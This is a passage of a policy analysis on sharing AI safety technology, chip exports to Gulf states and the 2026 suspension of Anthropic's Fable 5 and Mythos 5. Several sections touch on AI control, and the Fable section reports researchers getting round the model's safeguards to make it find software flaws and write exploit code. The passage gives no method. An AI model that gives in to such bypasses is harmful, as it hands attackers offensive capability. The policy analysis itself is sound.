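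A rival could also plant a backdoor in the verification tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This is close to what worked with the Soviet Union, since each state can read the design and build its own copy. Developing the tools jointly could also help, because a state is more likely to trust an inspection tool that it helped to design.

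**Shared protocols** are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident, criteria for judging companies' safety plans, and standards for protecting model weights against theft. They get the lowest rating on every risk because they mostly record what all sides already know. The main danger is political, since states and companies often use standard-setting to favour their own industries. In one example from Bucknall and colleagues, who consider such misuse the exception, Chinese actors pushed through international telecommunications standards that suited them and then enforced these on foreign companies in China.

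**Infrastructure** covers the tools and machines that researchers use, from testing software to a shared cluster of AI chips. It is riskier to share because it has so many uses. A cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train a weapon system, and a partner who helps to build it can tamper with it. But the risk varies a lot within the category, and general testing platforms such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot probably expose nothing sensitive.

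**Evaluations**, the tests themselves, are riskier to share than the platforms that run them. Techniques that draw out a model's full abilities during a test can also be used to get more out of it elsewhere. For example, researchers found that models solved many problems much better when told to think step by step, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons contains specialist knowledge about such weapons, and a state that wants a dangerous model could use the test to measure its progress. Tests for bias or false statements are much less risky to share.

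Bucknall and colleagues judged only the risks of sharing in each area and explicitly left the benefits for later work. This limits how useful their ranking is to a government, because sharing tends to be less risky when the other side learns less from it. Protocols look safest partly because they transfer so little. PALs were worth sharing because the risk was low and the Soviet Union could still learn something useful.

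### How others have used the ranking

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reaches a similar but more cautious view. It also starts from the PAL case, and warns that by helping to make China's AI safer, the United States could also advance it. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether and instead discuss risk management and incident reporting.

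Scientists at two meetings in Singapore were more ambitious. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of the first meeting, cites Bucknall and colleagues and lists certain verification mechanisms, risk management standards and risk evaluations as possible areas for cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations a harder area.

The follow-up, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua University. It argues that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn, except for sensitive intellectual property, often does little or no harm to the parties' competitive positions. Its priorities include harder tests of models'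 ability to carry out cyberattacks. Based on the 2025 ratings, such tests would be among the riskier things to develop with a rival.

### Is there a lock for AI?

Designers could add a PAL to a weapon without making its explosion bigger, but AI safety methods often change the model itself, which may also make it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the ones those people preferred. This makes models less likely to produce harmful answers, but it also makes them better at following instructions, which is useful to any user, including an army.

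Casper and colleagues provide more evidence for this objection than they seem to intend. They report that doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to the use of AI agents, and that progress on safety therefore enables innovation as well as protecting people. If that is right, a state that gives its rival a way to make agents reliable removes one of the rival's main reasons not to use them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that sharing safety technology brings little or no competitive disadvantage.

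Wider use can also cancel the gain in safety. Suppose a rival runs 100 risky AI systems, each with a 0.1% chance a year of an accident that harms other countries. It can expect one such accident every ten years. A shared method that halves the chance reduces this to one every twenty years. But if the rival then doubles its systems to 200, the rate returns to one every ten years. Before sharing a safety method, a state should therefore ask how much more the rival will use risky AI once it feels safe.

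The objection is weaker for methods that work outside the model. Standards for guarding model weights resemble a PAL fairly closely, because they keep unauthorised people away from a system without improving it. Monitors that watch a model's behaviour and can stop it also resemble a PAL. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could cooperate on testing such monitors without the risks of testing the models themselves. Some other methods remove abilities. Casper and colleagues want developers to share filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, and such a filter shouldn't make a model more capable. It could still reveal what its developers consider dangerous, so the sender would have to be careful.

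Researchers have proposed "Permissive Action Links for AI", but a lock built into a chip or a model would raise the same suspicion in the receiver as a lock in a warhead. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Sharing a design for the receiver to build itself would help, as it did in 1962, but only if the receiver can make the necessary hardware.

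The United States also had a working lock to describe in 1962, whereas nobody has an equally dependable way to keep a powerful AI system under control. Bucknall and colleagues describe current methods as fragile. For the hardest problems, rivals would have to do the research together instead of handing over a finished answer. According to Ding, this kind of cooperation needs the most trust.

How much risk a state should accept to share safety technology depends on which danger it fears most. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers of a race between the United States and China, which are that a rival pulls ahead, that the race leads to war, and that humanity loses control of AI. They want the United States to pursue safety both on its own and with others. If the first danger is the largest, a state should keep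 to itself any safety method that would also strengthen its rival. If the third is the largest, the case for sharing is much stronger, because a loss of control in one country could be a disaster for every country.

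## Transferring chips and computing power: the United States and the Gulf states

A state takes on more risk when it sells AI chips than when it shares knowledge, such as how a lock works. Until 2025 the United States barred large shipments to the Gulf states because it feared that the chips would end up in China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Between May 2025 and November 2026, however, it made chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

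### What the United States agreed to sell

On 15 May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data centres, starting with 1 gigawatt. G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, leads the consortium behind the project. The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) places the campus under a new framework between the two governments. In the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies will operate the data centres and offer cloud services across the region. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

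Unnamed sources told Reuters that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, the Arab Times reported. The US Commerce Department's first approval, in November 2025, was much smaller. It allowed G42 and Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Business Recorder put the price of 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts including cooling, 35,000 chips would use only 7% of the campus's first gigawatt.

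The UAE has since gained much easier access to advanced AI chips than Saudi Arabia. Since 10 July 2026, the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) has let the Emirati government, G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies receive these chips in the UAE without a licence. Other companies there still need one. According to the political economist June Park in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), Saudi Arabia has a licence that the United States can revoke for a specific product or user. The US Commerce Department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes Qatar's deal of November 2026, which has the largest announced figure.

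| Receiving state | What the United States has approved | Who gets the chips |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent (November 2025); no licence needed for approved buyers since July 2026 | G42 in 2025; since July 2026 also Core42, the Emirati government and eight American companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent (November 2025) | Humain, which also plans a 500-megawatt site with the American company xAI |
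| Qatar | Up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 | Up to 100,000 for QAI, a state-owned company, and up to 200,000 for American companies' data centres in Qatar |

These are all permissions to buy. The Commerce Department's announcements don't give the number of chips delivered and reveal little about the security conditions. The 2025 approvals require "rigorous" security and reporting. For Qatar, the department mentions rules on physical access, remote access and customer identity checks, and says its earlier deals in the region contain similar rules. The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), monitors compliance. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends publishing the requirements, which seems right, since outsiders can't otherwise judge how strict they are.

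One condition for the UAE is public. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or the US government renews it. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a clause. They don't know whether registering the companies in an American state would be enough, or whether an American owner would have to buy a majority stake. Park expects Abu Dhabi to seek a renewal instead of restructuring. If the United States insisted on restructuring, the UAE would have to choose between control of its leading AI company and that company's access to the best chips.

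The UAE gets the means to become a major supplier of computing power, and in exchange it has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. In July it reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). The US government also cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran as a reason for the July rule, so the chips are partly a reward for military cooperation.

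### Chips, remote access or training

A state can help another develop AI by shipping chips, renting out computing power over the internet, or training specialists. These methods leave the sending state with very different amounts of control.

| | Shipping chips | Renting remote compute | Training specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps physical control | The receiving state | The sending state | Nobody, since the skill is in people's heads |
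| What a cheat could divert | The chips themselves, or computing time on them | Computing time, and any model trained with it | The specialists' skills, if they move to a forbidden employer or project |
| What the sending state can cut off | Later deliveries, spare parts and software updates | All further use, at once | Further courses, but nothing already learned |

The Gulf agreements fall between the first two columns. Up to two thirds of Qatar's chips will go into data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The American operator decides who can log in, and can lock a customer out within minutes. But Qatar controls the territory, and Harack and colleagues warn that a state leaving an agreement might seize hardware there. Keeping chips abroad also exposes them to attack. In March 2026, strikes during the war with Iran damaged two of Amazon's data centre zones in the UAE. Amazon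 said in September that it couldn't restore access to data held only in one of its zones there.

Renting gives the sending state the most control, which the receiving state may dislike. The provider can end the service, and whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. Estonia has partly solved this problem for its government databases by keeping copies in a data centre in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian permission. Few hosts would offer such terms for a large AI cluster, because they would have no way to check for misuse.

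*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists technical talent, computing power and data as resources that states could share. It also distinguishes the motives for sharing. Some supporters want poorer countries to be able to shape AI for themselves, while leading states may want partners who support their foreign policy. Training engineers suits the first aim well, since a country keeps their skills even if it falls out with the state that taught them. A state that mainly wants leverage has reason to rent out computing power instead, since it can later cut off access.

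Governments try to control what foreigners learn. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, and the July 2026 rule relaxes this for Emiratis under certain conditions. A licence can cover access to a particular design or manual, but not an engineer's general experience. Training alone transfers less immediate capacity than a shipment of chips, because graduates of a training programme still need chips to build a large model.

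### Checking that the chips are still there

Inspectors can start from a registry when they check chips that a state has openly bought, though finding undeclared data centres is a separate problem. The registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. The seller enters each chip when it ships, and the owner reports any later sale, move or loss. If somebody smuggles a chip out, the registry still shows its old location.

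A registry can't cover chips that were in circulation before it began unless their owners come forward. Harack and colleagues accept that tracking will be imperfect, but think tracking a substantial and growing share of the world's chips would still be useful. Repairs are another weak point, because AI chips often fail and a data centre that reports a chip as broken might have sold it. To check, inspectors would have to see the broken chip or be present when engineers replace it.

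Malaysia is introducing part of such a system. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use helps to reveal when many chips are missing, since a hall full of working chips draws a lot of electricity, but it is much less useful when only a small share are. If 1,000 chips out of 100,000 disappear, consumption falls by about 1%, which ordinary changes in workload could hide.

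Location checks can run more often than visits and don't require anyone to enter the building. One method relies on the speed of light:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to make the journey twice, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Abu Dhabi could therefore show that a chip is not in China, whose nearest border is more than 2,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem more distant by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The main weakness is that anyone who extracts the chip's key could put it in a cheap device near the server and send the chip elsewhere.

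Inspectors can confirm the results on site. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling networks. Inspectors could not check every chip in a large data centre, but checking a random sample is still effective.

Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. An inspector picks an entry at random and asks to see that chip. The chance that it is in place is 99%. The chance that *n* such checks all find the chip in place is about 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 37% for 100 checks and roughly 5% for 300. Checking 300 chips, or 0.3% of the total, therefore gives the inspector about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

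This result depends on several assumptions. The registry must list all the chips, and the inspector must choose from it in a way that the operator can't predict. Once the operator knows which chips the inspector wants to see, it must not have time to bring them in from another site. The inspector must also be able to recognise a fake, or a cheap chip with a copied serial number. Finally, if the operator can explain each missing chip as a clerical error or a repair, the inspector won't have proved a violation.

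The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing, so a theft of a given size is harder to detect in a larger stock. For the same 95% chance of noticing that 1,000 chips are gone, an inspector needs about 100 checks in a stock of 35,000, the number approved for Humain, and about 900 in a stock of 300,000, the number approved for Qatar. Even 900 checks are quite manageable if the inspector gets access.

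None of these checks would reveal a forbidden customer using the chips over the internet, since every chip could still be in its rack with the right serial number.

### Denial: the American rule of November 2026

Chinese companies made wide use of this gap. As the United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the gap to an ambiguity in a 2023 rule. The rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention computing power delivered as a service. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also advised that providing computing power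 was not an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes most of the gap. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chips' computing power, or about 750 H100s at maximum output.

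Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule treats data centres as one if they are linked to share work, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies. Data centres that already rent chips to Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

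Private companies do much of the checking. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre identifies its customers and any Chinese owners behind them, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if the data centre won't provide this information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. This discourages secrecy, because a data centre that refuses to answer loses its supply of chips. Exporters also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to American companies there are exempt, subject to monthly reports.

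This system also covers the Gulf states. G42's approval lets it receive chips without a licence, but the July rule leaves in place restrictions on forbidden uses, including the new control. G42 would therefore need a licence to rent computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies.

A customer could still get around the rule by renting the equivalent of 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres, perhaps through front companies. If it combined them for one training run, the sites might legally count as linked, but no operator would know about the other nine. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

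### What gets through anyway

Smugglers can get around any rule that relies on honest exporters. Nvidia's B300 chips, which Chinese companies can't legally buy, recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The US government has reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on its list of restricted companies. It is also unclear whether Chinese companies used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy advanced chips without the necessary licences (Quartz, 2026). In May 2026, BIS issued guidance that a licence is necessary wherever such a subsidiary is. These cases show that Chinese companies can get restricted chips despite the controls, but not how many they get.

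The United States has also openly allowed chip sales to China. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of some older chips case by case, on condition that the US government receives 25% of the revenue. According to House of Representatives committee records described in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, BIS then approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, more than 30% of them for companies on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged military links. The approvals were still selective, since Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 chip sales to China in the three months to October, and has since stopped shipping the chip there.

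The United States therefore denies China some chips and sells it others. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule, saying that the most advanced chips should not be for sale to America's "foremost enemy". The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest line, so selling it doesn't strictly contradict that principle. But 880,000 older chips still provide a lot of computing power, and a rule that caps rentals at 750 H100s achieves less if the same customers can buy tens of thousands of H200s with a licence.

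### Should the United States sell to the Gulf?

Supporters of the Gulf sales argue that the country with the most computing power on its side will lead in AI, and that the United States can't build enough at home. The Middle East Institute calls the competition with China a "compute marathon" and wants Gulf data centres to add to the American total. The Gulf has cheap energy, available land and wealthy governments.

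The sales also give the United States influence over its partners. G42 has divested from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and the UAE has promised tighter export controls. If the United States had refused to sell, the UAE and Saudi Arabia could have turned further towards Chinese suppliers, and Huawei already runs a cloud service in Saudi Arabia. Once a country has built its data centres around Nvidia's chips and software from Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, it can't easily switch. This dependence also has drawbacks for the buyer. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reported that turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive resigned in November 2026 and was then reappointed, threatened to complicate the Gulf's plans.

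Critics worry about leakage, and the cases from South-East Asia justify that worry. When American companies run the site and know their customers, the Gulf arrangements have better safeguards than an ordinary sale. The safeguards are harder to assess for chips that go directly to G42, Humain or QAI, because the detailed conditions are secret. The Commerce Department also has the awkward job of both promoting and policing these exports. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether an Emirati firm's $500 million purchase of 49% of the Trump family's crypto company influenced the chip approvals.

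The other objection is that the United States loses leverage with each delivery, because it can threaten to withhold chips it hasn't shipped but can do little about those already installed. It still keeps some leverage, since chips go out of date within a few years and the buyer will want the next generation. Delivering in stages also helps. Qatar's approvals run through 2028, and the April 2027 deadline gives the United States an early chance to review G42's conduct.

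A bigger difficulty is that the United States and the Gulf depend on each other. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between the large American cloud companies and the Gulf, and doubts that even a change of power in Congress would reverse the policy. If he is right, a threat to cut off the UAE isn't very credible, because carrying it out would also endanger American data centres there and Emirati investment in the United States.

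The United States could also use its leverage to promote AI safety. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading states could make access to AI's benefits depend on compliance with safety rules, much as nuclear suppliers help states that give up nuclear weapons. The published terms of the Gulf agreements cover who may use the chips and where, but they don't limit the size of the models that G42 or Humain may train or require testing for dangerous abilities. The United States could add such terms most easily before the chips arrive.

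## Giving other countries access to models: the American suspension of June 2026

A country can use advanced AI without owning or renting any chips if a foreign company runs a model for it over the internet. Under this arrangement, called API access, the company keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from the two most capable models of Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, three days after their release. No agreement between states protected these users, so the episode helps show what such an agreement would need to contain.

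### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to vetted partners who use it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

The US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for all users, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

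According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was alarmed because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many of them found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested could write the same code. Anthropic has a stake in the result, but others can repeat the test, and if the result is right, the order kept very little from hackers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

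Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos. Anthropic first offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in late May, but ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

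### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world. The letters are also quick to issue. Kessler said they don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications get.

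Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law supports the order. The department cited two provisions. One concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, and the other allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither establishes that using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export.

The rule that treats a release of technology to a foreigner as an export doesn't clearly apply either, because a Fable user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. The government could reply that users can train a copy of the model on its answers, so giving them access amounts to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review compares the answers to object code, the form of a program that computers execute. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules expressly exclude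 object code from this kind of export.

A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Even a strong case would have done little for foreign users, because the controls lasted 18 days and few lawsuits finish that quickly.

### How allies and companies responded

Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that the European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners. The French AI and Digital Council, France's official advisory body on digital policy, called for European computing power and European models. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) described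 the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

The G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France that week. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes President Macron's push for access through "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. At a lunch with the leaders, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. According to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026), Canada supported the proposal, but the lunch produced nothing binding.

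The suspension probably did little damage to most users. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considers comparable to Fable, stayed on sale, and that few European public services depended on American models. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software had more to do. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find every tool that called the model.

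The losses were more serious for defenders who used Mythos, because flaws in their systems went unfixed for longer. Organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, had used it to search their systems for weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

Around the time the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models, warn it promptly about misuse, and provide computing power for tests. A presidential order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree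 on "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow this path.

Allies have no formal part in that process, though it affects what their citizens can use. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

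### Using a model or holding a copy

A state that wants to be safe from such orders could ask for the model weights themselves. Harack and colleagues list API access and the transfer of a completed model separately in their catalogue, and the two arrangements divide control in almost opposite ways.

| | API access | Transfer of a completed model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The provider | The receiving state |
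| What the sending side must prove | That it serves the agreed model and doesn't copy the user's data | That the file is the agreed model and contains no backdoor |
| What the receiving side must prove | That its users don't resell access or put it to forbidden uses | That it guards the weights, keeps the safeguards and passes nothing on |
| What the sending state can cut off | All further use, at once | Later versions and technical help |
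| What the receiving state needs at home | An internet connection | Enough AI chips and skilled staff |

A government that buys API access needs to know which model is answering. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic normally passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. A dishonest provider could save money by switching to a weaker model without telling the user.

The user can test for this with questions whose answers it knows. Suppose the agreed model gets 80% of them right and a cheaper one 60%. About 55 questions would distinguish them, with a 5% risk of error either way. But if the provider sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model, the expected score drops only to 78%, so the user needs about 4,500 questions. The questions must also look like ordinary work, or the provider could give them special treatment. Confidential computing might offer better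 proof. The provider's chip would certify a fingerprint of the weights that produced each answer, and the user would compare it with the fingerprint of the model it had approved.

The same hardware could keep the provider from copying what users type, which matters to a ministry or a bank. But this privacy is hard to combine with safety, because Anthropic looks for misuse partly by analysing patterns in past use, which requires records. An agreement would have to settle which records the provider keeps, for how long, and who may read them.

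Transferring a model's weights ends the user's dependence on the provider's servers, but it also removes most of the provider's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards. A state that held the weights could run the model without the classifiers, and could fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. When Anthropic responded to Amazon's report, it could upgrade the protection for every Fable user at once. If the weights had been held abroad, it would have had to ask each holder to install the new classifier.

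Inspectors would also find weights much harder to track than chips, because a thief can copy a file without removing the original. The receiving state could limit the number of people with access, keep the weights encrypted except on the chips that run them, and let the sender inspect these arrangements, but this would not prove that no copy existed. The sender therefore has to trust the receiver about as much as it trusts its own laboratories, and few pairs of states are likely to have that much trust when it comes to the most capable models.

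### Copying a model through its answers

Developers can also copy a strong model's abilities through an API, using a method called distillation. They send the model a large number of questions, collect the answers and train their own model to imitate them. The copy is usually imperfect, but it can cost far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. If the provider cuts off access, the developers can still train on the answers they already have.

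On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale since late 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5. *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (Gokce, 2026) reports that a White House official had already accused Moonshot on 22 July of distilling Fable for its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 had by then been on general sale for less than four weeks in total, so if the charge is true, copying a model can bring benefits very quickly.

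The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes how the companies allegedly disguised themselves. They opened fraudulent accounts and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying information. They also used a grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access in countries where the American companies don't offer it. When a provider blocked one route, the operators automatically switched to another.

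Limits on each account are a weak defence against this. If a provider allows 200 requests a day, a company with 1,000 accounts can still collect 10 million answers in 50 days. Resellers in third countries could also pass an ally's legitimate access on to everyone else, much as data centres in South-East Asia let Chinese companies use restricted chips. A state that wants reliable access would probably have to police resale on its own territory.

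China rejected the accusations. Its foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to "high-level self-reliance", according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called the charges baseless, but spent most of its reply defending distillation. It described distillation as a neutral method used worldwide and said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry also objected to the geographical restrictions in American companies' terms of use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

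The Commerce Ministry has a point about the technique, which the American agencies accept has legitimate uses. American AI companies also face lawsuits for training on other people's copyrighted work. But fraudulent accounts and disguised traffic, if the agencies are right about them, are hard to present as normal business. The agencies are fairly cautious about the Chinese state's role. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) quotes them as saying that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than that the government directed them.

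One American countermeasure would make access agreements harder to verify. The agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A foreign ministry that makes millions of legitimate requests might be mistaken for a distiller and get worse answers without knowing it. An agreement could avoid this by registering large official users in advance and stating whether they may train models on what they receive.

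### What would have kept access open in June?

A treaty could have required 30 days' notice, which would have let foreign users keep both models throughout the 18-day dispute. But governments rarely give up the right to act immediately on national security, the reason given in June, so a treaty with an ordinary security exception would not have prevented the suspension. A better clause would require the government to tell its partners what the danger is and, where possible, restrict only the dangerous function. Anthropic eventually solved the problem with roughly this kind of narrow restriction, using a classifier aimed at one technique.

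The treaty would also need a way to tell who is entitled to access. Even if the White House had granted Britain's request, Anthropic couldn't have identified the British users of Fable 5 that evening. Vetted organisations that used Mythos 5 would have been much easier to exempt, and a treaty could give them licences in advance. A breach of the treaty would be easy to detect, since every user notices a cut-off immediately, but a partner would also need some way to penalise the United States for it. AI Frontiers suggests that allies could build joint leverage, because the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. However, restrictions on chip equipment would hurt both sides and seem out of proportion to an 18-day suspension.

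**Hosting the model on the receiver's territory** would have made little difference on its own. The letter that ended the controls lifted licence requirements for exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic would therefore have had to shut down a server in Germany too. The host government could have prevented that only if it could keep the model running without Anthropic, which would in effect mean holding the weights. Hosting might still discourage a future order. American AI companies are short of computing power, and if the American government cuts off their foreign customers, it risks their access to foreign data centres.

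**Using several suppliers** would have protected most ordinary users, and largely did, because GPT-5.5 and the older Claude models remained available. But if Anthropic is right that no other model found software flaws as well as Mythos 5, those models couldn't replace it for that work. The protection is also weaker when all the suppliers are American. If two companies each have an independent 10% chance of a cut-off in a year, a customer of both has a 1% chance of losing both. If one government decides for both at once, the chance could be as high as 10%. The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 suggests this risk is realistic.

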